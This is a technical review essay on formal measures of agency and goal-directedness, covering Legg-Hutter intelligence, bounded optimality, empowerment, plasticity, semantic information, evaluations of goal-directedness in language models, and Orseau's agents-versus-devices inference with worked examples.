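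Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but in 2015 they knew of no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. Anyone who dismisses the machines as rigged needs such an account. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive weights for the machines themselves from how easily they can imitate one another, but the stable distribution his method needed does not exist.

Another option is to require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. This only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. The requirement would also have to be very strict. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine that keeps AIXI following a policy until the policy's expected reward falls below 0.001 needs only 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The length of the translation program in the other direction depends partly on the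 length of the policy's description, which is short for a policy like "do nothing".

Making the agent explore more is a better remedy. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a modified agent from 2013, explores deliberately, and its average performance approaches the best achievable whichever machine supplies the weights. But it has to explore even when it expects the actions to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this performance standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, because a very low reward is then the best it can achieve.

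*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but makes the more basic objection that Occam's razor doesn't justify giving simpler environments more weight. If they don't deserve more weight, finding a natural reference machine would not fix the measure.

Υ is best understood as a family of scores, one for each reference machine. Researchers who agree on a machine can, in principle, use its score to compare agents. A claim that one agent is more intelligent than another is incomplete without the reference machine, because a different machine could reverse the ranking.

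### Bounded optimality

AIXI is also an unfair standard for real machines, which need time to compute. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that a real machine can meet. Perfect rationality requires the best of all agent functions,

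f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E),

where V is the expected utility over a set of environments E. Bounded optimality requires the best program l among those that a given machine M can run,

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E),

where L_M is the set of such programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess against a given population of grandmasters. That program is bounded-optimal, although nobody knows which one it is.

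Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a mail-sorting machine that has to route each letter before the next one arrives. In a simplified version, the machine has three rules for choosing a bin. The rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their choices have expected values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. When that letter arrives, the machine acts on the best rule it has finished, or earns nothing if it has finished none. The table also includes alternative programs and a machine that runs every rule twice as fast.

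| Program | Expected value | Expected value on a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second rule only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second rule only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second rule only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three rules, fastest first | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The 7-second rule always recommends the best action, but on the slower machine it meets the deadline in only 30% of cases, and no program can do better than 0.25. On the faster machine, a program that uses only this rule is optimal. Bounded optimality therefore applies to the whole program, including the time it spends computing, rather than to each action by itself.

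Strictly bounded-optimal programs are hard to find for complex tasks, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, its worst-case results in all sufficiently complex environments are at least as good as those of any program on the original machine.

Bounded optimality is a fairer standard than perfect rationality, but it does not help identify systems that have goals. A mechanical clock, for example, can run only the program built into its gears, so it is bounded-optimal under every utility function.

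### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent is a policy that takes the history and a goal as inputs. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and two or more sequences can be joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out repairs in a set order or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

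An agent has failure rate δ and maximum goal depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds).

If the best policy would succeed 90% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 81% of the time. The textbook's vacuum cleaner fails this test even for goals of depth 1. If someone tells it to move right while it is on a dirty square, it sucks up the dirt instead, so its failure rate is 1. It can still be perfectly rational under its designer's measure, even though it can't follow any other instruction.

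Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that does well on this test must have learned how its environment works. If its failure rate is below 1 for goals up to some depth n greater than 1, its policy alone is enough to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is almost useless, but it falls to 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501.

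The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and see which it chooses. Suppose one goal is for a lever to work at most 30 times in 100 pulls, and the other is for it to work more often. A competent agent will choose the first if the lever works well under 30% of the time and the second if it works well over 30%. By changing the threshold until the agent switches goals, an observer can estimate how reliable the lever is without pulling it.

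The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also see the full state and follow a deterministic policy. These are strong restrictions, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about the hidden parts of an environment it only partly observes. But they assume nothing about how the agent was trained or built, and they don't require its preferences to be consistent. They also prove that the result fails for agents that only pursue goals for the next step, because such an agent can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about the probabilities.

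One experiment tested agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in small environments.

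The theorem shows that the policy contains the information needed to predict the environment, but Richens and colleagues point out that the agent may not use this information to plan. An observer could extract the same model from a giant lookup table with the same policy.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

An agent may fail because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. For them, goal-directedness is not how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, but how fully the system uses its capabilities to achieve a goal that someone gives it. They measure it as

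GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the best result that its capabilities allow. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm, its score is 0.67. A clumsy model can score 1 by doing its best. A score above 1 means that the testers underestimated what the model could do.

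All the tests take place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. There are four main tasks:

- **Information gathering.** The model builds the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%.
- **Cognitive effort.** The model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
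- **Plan and execute.** The model also has to build the two towers. There is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chose, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears in its input.
- **Combined.** The model builds the two towers without knowing the heights, so it has to measure the blocks first.

To find R_c, Everitt and colleagues test each component skill separately. For example, they ask a model only to estimate the height of one block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size but always chooses the best tower according to its estimates. They run 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

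In March and April 2025, the researchers tested three Gemini models from Google DeepMind, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores on information gathering and the combined task were close enough to 1 that the shortfall could be due to chance.

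The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

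The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and that order mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on information gathering, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Long inputs did not fully explain the shortfall either. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the component tasks one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than on the whole task.

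These results depend on the component tests measuring what a model can do. If a model performs below its ability on those tests too, R_c is too low and its score is too high. If it can do each part but can't work out how the parts fit together, the method counts a planning problem as a lack of effort, although this appeared to be rare in the logs. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model may have been trained to keep its answers short, and it could then get a low score because it is pursuing brevity instead of a better tower. The study is limited to one toy world and to models from early 2025 or before. It left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies.

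*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent may fail repeatedly because it lacks ability rather than because it lacks a goal. It therefore tests a language-model agent's capabilities first, then changes the agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to achieve an intermediate goal first. Harder tasks affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant cues that looked like goals. Its sensitivity to these cues is hard to explain by lack of effort alone, and a single performance score would not reveal it.

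### What the scores take for granted

In all of this work, the goal comes from outside the agent. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment supplies it as a reward. Russell and Subramanian state that the utility function is external to the agent, while Richens et al. and Everitt et al. give their agents instructions. The researchers also decide in advance what counts as an observation or an action.

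Once someone has made these choices, almost anything can get a score. A stone, described as an agent that always does nothing, has a universal intelligence above zero because some environments give a reward regardless of what the agent does. With a suitable reference machine, its score is close to the maximum. The scores measure how well a system achieves the goal it is given, so they can't be used to determine whether it has a goal of its own.

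## Measuring influence on the environment

Some researchers measure influence and leave goals out. They ask how much a system's actions can change what happens next, and how much events change what the system does. An observer can calculate both without choosing a performance measure. The tools come from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication over noisy lines.

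### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about something that can turn out in several ways. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair draw from four cards has 2 bits. Tossing a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits.

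Learning one thing often reduces uncertainty about another. If H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone learns X, the mutual information is the reduction,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Mutual information has the same value in both directions, so it can show that two variables are associated but not whether one causes the other. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's storm, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather.

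### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in *Empowerment* and a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a general substitute for utility functions, which designers have to write and adjust case by case. They treat the route from a system's actions, through the environment, to its sensors as a communication channel. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the actions could carry about what the system later observes:

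Emp = max_{p(a)} I(A; S′).

Here A is an action, or a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and S′ is the observation or state that follows. The maximum is over all probability distributions of A.

Suppose a system has two buttons, one for a green lamp and one for a red lamp. If it presses each button half the time, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp will light and has none left after learning which button it pressed. The mutual information between button and lamp is therefore 1 bit. No other mix of presses gives more, so the system's empowerment is also 1 bit. If the wrong lamp lights up one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

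| What the system can do | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| Press one of two buttons, each with its own lamp | 1 |
| The same, but the wrong lamp lights up one time in ten | 0.53 |
| The same, but the wrong lamp lights up half the time | 0 |
| The same, but the wrong lamp always lights up | 1 |
| Press one of two buttons that light the same lamp | 0 |
| Press the only button there is | 0 |

A lamp that always shows the wrong colour gives the system as much empowerment as one that always shows the right colour, because the system can still choose the colour. A system that could not see the lamps would have an empowerment of 0, because the measure counts only effects the system can sense.

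If every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate this in a survey also called *Empowerment*, using a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but on an open floor they lead to only 61 different squares, which gives 5.9 bits. From a corner of the same floor the agent can reach 21 squares (4.4 bits), and from the end of a long corridor only 6 (2.6 bits). An agent that sought high empowerment would therefore leave dead ends and head for open ground. Salge and colleagues compare this to the way people like to own a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open, because it keeps their options open.

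Empowerment also depends on what the system knows about its situation. Suppose that in half of all houses the lamp is on when the switch is up, and in the other half it is on when the switch is down. Averaged over the houses, both switch positions give the same mixture of light and dark, so empowerment is 0. If someone knows which kind of house they are in, their empowerment is 1 bit.

### What a system could do

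Empowerment measures what a system could do, because its definition takes a maximum. The policy the system actually follows doesn't appear in the formula. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a person who shares an environment with a robot. It uses the maximising policy to score the person's situation, not to predict what the person will do.

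Suppose the two-square vacuum cleaner is on square A and can suck, move left or move right. If A is dirty, moving left leaves the machine on a dirty A, sucking leaves it on a clean A, and moving right takes it to B. These are three different observations, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If A is clean, sucking and moving left lead to the same observation, and empowerment is 1 bit. Both figures apply to the textbook's rational cleaner and to the useless one that always tries to move right.

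Cleaning the square lowers the machine's empowerment, so a cleaner that tried to stay in high-empowerment states would have a reason to leave the dirt. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an empowerment-maximising system will not seek out a state its designer wants unless that state happens to have high empowerment.

Empowerment is therefore close to one component of capability, the reach of the system's actuators and sensors, and has little to do with rationality in the textbook sense. A high value is not evidence that a system pursues a goal, although a low value can show that it has no means of pursuing one by acting.

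### Plasticity

The textbook's agent also receives observations, and Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure how far these influence its actions. Ordinary mutual information will not do, because agent and environment influence each other in turn. They start from directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990:

I(X → Y) = Σ_i I(X_1, …, X_i ; Y_i | Y_1, …, Y_{i−1}).

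Each term is the information that the X's so far provide about the next Y, beyond what the earlier Y's provide. If it rains at random on half of all mornings and a man takes an umbrella exactly when it rains, 1 bit a day flows from the rain to the umbrella and none flows back. Abel and colleagues generalise the formula to any two stretches of time, so it can measure, for example, the influence of this week's observations on next week's actions. An agent's plasticity is the largest directed information from observations to actions in any of a chosen set of environments.

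The two cleaners differ in plasticity. The textbook cleaner sucks or moves depending on what it senses, so if the starting square is dirty with probability one half, its first observation carries 1 bit of information about its next action. The cleaner that always tries to move right has zero plasticity in every environment. So do the thermostat stuck at 20 degrees and any system whose actions depend only on the time or on its own past actions.

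Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. This is stricter than Russell and Norvig's definition, which counts a clock as an agent even though it perceives nothing. But agents and environments are both rules that respond to a history, so either can be relabeled as the other. The paper's main theorem is therefore that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice plays poker against Bob, the influence of his play on hers is both his empowerment and her plasticity. This symmetry is harmless when both are players, but it also means that a floor meets the condition for agency whenever the vacuum cleaner interacting with it does.

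Determinism causes another difficulty. Abel and colleagues point out that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because its observations could not have been different. By symmetry, a deterministic agent has zero empowerment if we consider only the policy it actually follows, because its past observations already fix its next action. A rational agent in a Markov decision process never needs to randomise, so on this reading a perfectly rational agent could fail the test. Taking the maximum over all possible policies avoids this, but then the empowerment half of the test again does not depend on what the system does.

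The two quantities also limit each other. With two possible actions and two possible observations, their sum over the same stretch of time cannot exceed 1 bit per step. In one of the paper's examples, a mouse walks through a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. The lever has no effect on the lamp in the first room and fully controls it in the last. In the rooms between, it works some of the time, and otherwise the lamp changes at random. The mouse gets the most new information to respond to in the first room and has the most control in the last.

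Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, built agents that maximise only plasticity. In an environment with two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Its empowerment was zero because they measured it for the policy in use, which was deterministic. In a larger world, the agent had to choose between a room where it could move freely and one where every action sent it to a random square. It headed for the random room, which would be a poor choice by most performance measures because its actions there made no difference.

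### Information needed for survival

Plasticity counts every response equally, whether or not it benefits the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to identify the information that matters to a system by asking what it needs to continue existing. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a period of time and a starting distribution for both.
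2. Choose a viability function, which gives the degree to which the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's states. A living bird stays within a tiny share of the arrangements its matter could take, so its entropy is low and its viability high.
3. Scramble the correlations between the system and its environment, and let time run.
4. Compare the system's viability at the end with what it would have been without the scrambling.

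The value of the information a system has about its environment is how much better the system survives there than after being swapped into another environment of the same kind. Rocks swapped between fields are as likely to crumble within a year as before, so their information has almost no value. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean also last about as long as before. But more of the birds that have hidden food for the winter die if they are moved to an unfamiliar forest, where their memories are useless. The value can also be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

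A system's semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation with its environment that preserves its full viability. If a bird's brain holds 20 bits about the forest and 6 of them are enough to keep the bird alive just as reliably, the bird has 6 bits of semantic information, and the other 14 are meaningless by this definition.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call self-maintenance an intrinsic goal because no outside scientist assigns it. They contrast it with rewards and utilities, which are meaningful to the scientist who chose them, and with theories that derive an organism's goals from natural selection. In those theories, a black spot in a frog's vision means "fly" because snapping at black spots fed the frog's ancestors. This explanation depends on the frog's past, so it does not extend to a newly built machine. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account applies to anything with a state and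 surroundings.

This is the best answer so far to the question of whose goal a system pursues, but it is partial because the researcher still chooses the boundary, the period, the starting distribution and the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing some of these to maximise semantic information, which would leave less to the researcher's judgment. The choice of boundary can even reverse the result. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, so the information that guides the sting has negative value if the system is the bee, but positive value if the system is the hive, because it helps the hive survive.

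A bigger limitation is that the method allows only one goal, survival. Knowing where the dirt is doesn't make a vacuum cleaner less likely to fall apart, so the method counts that information as meaningless, even though a rational cleaner depends on it. Everything a chess program knows about the board is meaningless for the same reason. Low entropy is also an imperfect stand-in for survival, since a bird frozen solid has low entropy too. And information can help a system survive without the system acting in order to survive. The method measures whether a system's correlations with its environment keep it going, not whether it chose the best available action, as the textbook definition requires.

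### Choice, effect and asymmetry

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for agency. S is the state or information the system acts on, A is its action, and S′ is the outcome.

- **Choice.** H(A | S) > 0, so the state does not fully determine the action.
- **Effect.** I(A; S′ | S) > 0, so the action changes the outcome beyond what the state already predicts.
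- **Asymmetry.** ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) differs from zero. Predicting the outcome from the state and action is then easier or harder than working back from the outcome to the state and action.

Hafez and colleagues tested the asymmetry condition on 600 simulations of a double pendulum, a physical system that takes no actions, and found ΔH very close to zero. They then tested 21 trained reinforcement learning agents that controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and found an average ΔH of −0.56. ΔH was also negative in 34 sets of conversations between a small language model and larger ones. They conclude that such systems have agency but not intelligence, which in their theory requires a system to monitor how well its own actions and observations predict each other, and to change what it can sense and do when they no longer predict each other well.

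These results show less than they seem to. Expanding the two entropies gives ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, A). In a long recording of the pendulum, S and S′ are the same series shifted by one step, and there is no A, so ΔH has to be close to zero, as it would be for a series of coin tosses. For an agent whose distribution of states stays the same over time, the formula reduces to −H(A | S), which is the choice condition with a minus sign. In the conversations, S is the whole exchange so far and S′ is a single prompt, so ΔH should be negative whether or not the model has agency.

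A random light switch meets all three conditions. Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability, and at each step a coin toss determines whether the switch is flipped. Then H(A | S) is 1 bit, I(A; S′ | S) is 1 bit and ΔH is −1 bit. Hafez and colleagues also define a measure of how closely states, actions and outcomes are related, P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)). It is 1/3 for the light switch, about the same as the 0.33 they report for the trained HalfCheetah agents. A working thermostat fails the choice condition because the temperature and the setting determine what it does. Every rational agent whose policy is a deterministic function of S fails it too. The conditions require randomness, which the textbook definition does not, but they don't require actions to depend on what the system observes or to lead to anything good.

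The measures may be more useful for detecting faults. The researchers disturbed the HalfCheetah agents, for instance by adding noise to the sensors or increasing gravity. An alarm based on P, ΔH and the two entropies in ΔH detected 89% of the disturbances, while an alarm based on reward detected 44%. Part of that gap may be because the first alarm had four triggers and the second had only one.

### Cases where the answer should be zero

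*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses empowerment but first checks it on systems that have no control over anything. One of these systems has only one available action in every state. It still moves, but its empowerment is correctly 0 bits over one, two and three steps.

In the other case, an external schedule sets a bit that determines what happens next, and the system's own actions have no effect. Empowerment is 0 if the modeller correctly treats the schedule as part of the environment, but 1 bit if the modeller mistakes it for the system's action. Someone who has only a log of events could easily make this mistake. For example, a home assistant might record "good night" at the moment a timer turns off the lights. To find out whether the assistant or the timer controls the lights, an observer has to make the assistant record the message at some other time and see whether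 the lights go out.

Ye's *From Prediction to Self* (2026) proposes a different measure, "agency gain", which seems open to the same mistake. Agency gain is the reduction in prediction error when a model is given the system's action. To check that the advantage is causal, Ye replaces the action in the model's input with zero and looks for a rise in the error. But a model that relied on the timer's schedule would also get worse without it, so this check alone would not reveal the mistake.

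Tsiokos also requires that the system be able to keep itself going, a condition that empowerment lacks. In a simulated world, a system moves around a ring, draws on a budget and repairs random damage. A state is viable if some action within the system's budget is certain to keep it within the safe states from then on. There are 64 viable states when repair is available and none otherwise. Tsiokos measures empowerment in the viable states, counting only the action sequences within the system's budget. Raising the system's skill, so that its moves go wrong less often, increases median empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits.

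Viability here requires only that a suitable action exists, whether or not the system takes it. A system that never repairs itself therefore has as many viable states as one that always does, provided repair is among its options. A further test, of whether the system stays recognisably the same object over time, does depend on the policy. The modeller also decides which states are safe, and this reintroduces a small performance measure.

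Tsiokos acknowledges that empowerment is not a theory of goals, since an aimless system can have a great deal of it and a strongly goal-directed one very little. A thermostat that can only turn a heater on or off has at most 1 bit of empowerment per step, however well it keeps the room at 20 degrees.

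## Agent or device: the probability that a system pursues a goal

Performance scores take a system's goal as given, and empowerment leaves goals out. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the claim that a system pursues a goal as a hypothesis and calculates its probability from the system's behavior. The alternative hypothesis is that the system is a device, which an observer can describe by its input-output rule without mentioning a goal.

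Any system can be described as an agent or as a device, so the choice depends on which description predicts its behaviour better without being too complicated. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that can play Go at a high level by reacting to the board without searching ahead, is a much clearer case. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so a purely reactive system can count as an agent on this approach.

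### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's version from 2000 picks the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Later versions allow for mistakes, for instance by assuming that people are more likely to choose an action the more valuable it is to them. Unlike a robot that only copies a driver, one that has worked out what the driver wants can apply this on roads the driver never took, and may drive better than the driver.

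Inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that a system has a goal, so they would return a reward even for a record of a stone's movements. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) distinguishes identifying which goal a system is optimising, as inverse reinforcement learning does, from measuring to what extent it is optimising one. Orseau and colleagues use a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the probability that the system is an agent at all.

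### Two mixtures of models

The observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. If x stands for the observations so far and y for the actions, the two averages, or mixtures, are

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x) for devices, and

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x) for agents.

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d would have produced these actions, and π_u(y | x) is the same for an agent with utility function u. The weights w are the prior probabilities of the models within each mixture. Agent and device start out equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

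P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

If the agent mixture gave the observed actions a probability of 1 in 100 and the device mixture gave them 1 in 900, the probability of "agent" would be 90%.

To predict what the system will do if it is an agent, the observer works out which actions are best under each utility function, then assigns probability 1 − ε to the system choosing one of these and ε to it choosing some other action. With ε = 0, this is the rational agent of Russell and Norvig's textbook. They use it as a standard, so a system that falls short of it has done badly. Here it is part of a hypothesis about the system, and if the system's actions don't match, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

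### Averaging over the error rate

The observer doesn't know ε either. Orseau and colleagues treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and average over them, which gives a simple formula.

1. Suppose the system has taken T actions, k of which were best for the utility function u. At step t there were A possible actions, and n_t of them were best.
2. For a fixed ε, the probability of the whole sequence is C × (1 − ε)^k × ε^(T−k). The factor C contains 1/n_t for every step at which the system chose a best action, and 1/(A − n_t) for every other step, because the model chooses at random within each group.
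3. C does not depend on ε, so averaging over ε only requires the integral of (1 − ε)^k ε^(T−k) from 0 to 1.
4. This is a standard integral, the Beta function, and equals k!(T − k)!/(T + 1)!.
5. The result is π_u(y | x) = C × k!(T − k)!/(T + 1)!.

Suppose there are four possible actions and only one is best. The formula gives a probability of 1/11 to a system that takes the best action ten times out of ten, 1/330 to one that takes it nine times, and about 1 in 670,000 to one that takes it five times. Guessing each action at random would give about 1 in a million. A goal is therefore still a much better explanation than random guessing if the system makes a few mistakes, but hardly better if it explains only half the actions.

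### Results in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a machine that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contains four equally weighted goals, one for reaching each balloon. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what lies ahead in that direction, which can be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. This gives 24 contexts, and a device has a rule for each. One such device turns whenever it meets a wall and otherwise keeps going.

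The device mixture learns such rules from the record. In each context, it gives an action the probability (m + 1)/(n + 4), where n is the number of earlier visits to that context and m is how often the machine took that action there. The first prediction is 1/4. If the machine keeps taking the same action in that context, the probability rises to 2/5, then 1/2, and so on.

The table gives the negative log likelihood for each mixture, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. Lower numbers mean better predictions. Because the priors are equal, the odds are the ratio of the two likelihoods, so a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

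| What the machine did | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, over 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, over 100 billion to 1 |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

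Guessing at random would cost 34.7 for the 25 circling steps, so the agent mixture did worse than guessing. The wall-follower might tempt an observer to say that it wants to avoid walls, but a short reactive rule predicts its moves far better than any of the four goals does. (The paper prints the gap between the hypotheses as 17.24 in this case, while its own likelihoods give 25.46. The device wins either way.)

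The slow route shows how far the method departs from the textbook's use of rationality. If the machine never walked into a wall, 15 of its 66 moves took it further from the balloon. Russell and Norvig would call that irrational for a machine that knew the map and wanted the balloon. Yet the odds in favour of "agent" are about a hundred times higher than for the machine that went straight to its target, because the longer route provides more evidence. The probability therefore measures how sure the observer should be that the system is an agent, not how rational the system is or how strongly it pursues its goal.

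On the random moves, guessing would have had a loss of 138.6, lower than that of either mixture, so neither had found a useful pattern. The method still gives "device" a probability of 92%, because its only other option is "agent". An observer who saw only that percentage could easily think that "device" explained the moves well.

### A machine that changes its mind

In another run, the machine sets off towards one balloon, then turns round and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this well. The ordinary agent mixture scores 92.14 and the device scores 64.49. Lower is better, so the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of "device".

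People often change goals halfway, so Orseau and colleagues also tried an agent mixture that allows for it. At step t, the system drops its current goal with probability 1/(t + 1). If it never changes its goal in T steps, the probability of this is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1), which comes to 1/(T + 1). The option to switch therefore adds at most ln(T + 1) to the score of a system that doesn't use it, or 4.6 over 100 steps. Each actual switch costs extra, so the mixture can't explain everything by inventing a new goal at every step. (The switching method doesn't combine well with the integral over ε, so they average over 50 fixed error rates instead.)

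With this change the agent mixture scores 30.30, and the odds now favour "agent" by about 700 trillion to 1. The behaviour is the same in both cases, and only the observer's list of possible agents has changed. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the devices had no matching option to change their rules halfway.

### What the answer depends on

The method solves the problem that, under the textbook definition, a constant utility function makes every policy rational. Such a function also makes every action equally good, so an agent that had one would act at random. Any regular behaviour is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that the system has one.

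Orseau and colleagues exclude goals that reward the system for doing whatever it does simply by choosing the four goals in advance. This also excludes reasonable goals. A guard who patrols in circles has a purpose, but patrolling is not on the list, so the guard would be classified as a device. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that any such list also assumes a level of detail. Winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain time are different goals, and a player's behaviour may fit both. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe their probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge.

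The experiments also assume that the machine knows the whole map. If the green balloon were in the west but the machine believed it was in the east, the machine would walk east to reach it, and the agent mixture would count most of its moves as mistakes. The general theory allows for an agent that is uncertain about its environment and learns, but the observer then has to model the agent's beliefs as well as its goals.

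The choice of devices matters just as much. These devices can't tell where they are, so they can't follow a winding route to a distant balloon except by luck, whereas a device with a separate rule for every square could. Such a device would predict a new route no better than guessing, but after the machine had repeated the route a few times, it would predict the moves very well without reference to a balloon. The observer would have to move the balloon to tell this device from an agent.

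The experimenters could also steer the machine through any sequence of moves. The runs therefore illustrate the method but don't show how often it would be right about systems whose goals are independently known.

### Including every goal and every device

Instead of using short lists, Orseau and colleagues would in principle include every device that a computer program can describe, giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), much as Legg and Hutter weight environments. Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of prior in 1964. If the system follows a computable rule with a program of ℓ bits, the mixture will eventually predict it almost as well as the rule itself, with a total extra loss of at most ℓ bits. Using a similar prior over utility functions would amount to inferring AIXI's reward from its behaviour.

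Unfortunately, this device mixture would contain all the agents too. A single program, an "interpreter", can take any utility function, work out the best policy and follow it. If the interpreter is c bits long, every agent reappears among the devices as a program only c bits longer. This means that

M_d ≥ 2^(−c) M_g,

so the odds in favour of "agent" can never exceed 2^c, however long the observer watches. If c were 10, the probability could never rise above 1,024/1,025. A real interpreter would be longer and the limit higher, but beyond it no amount of purposeful behaviour would make any difference. The distinction depends on planning being expensive, and this prior ignores the cost of computation.

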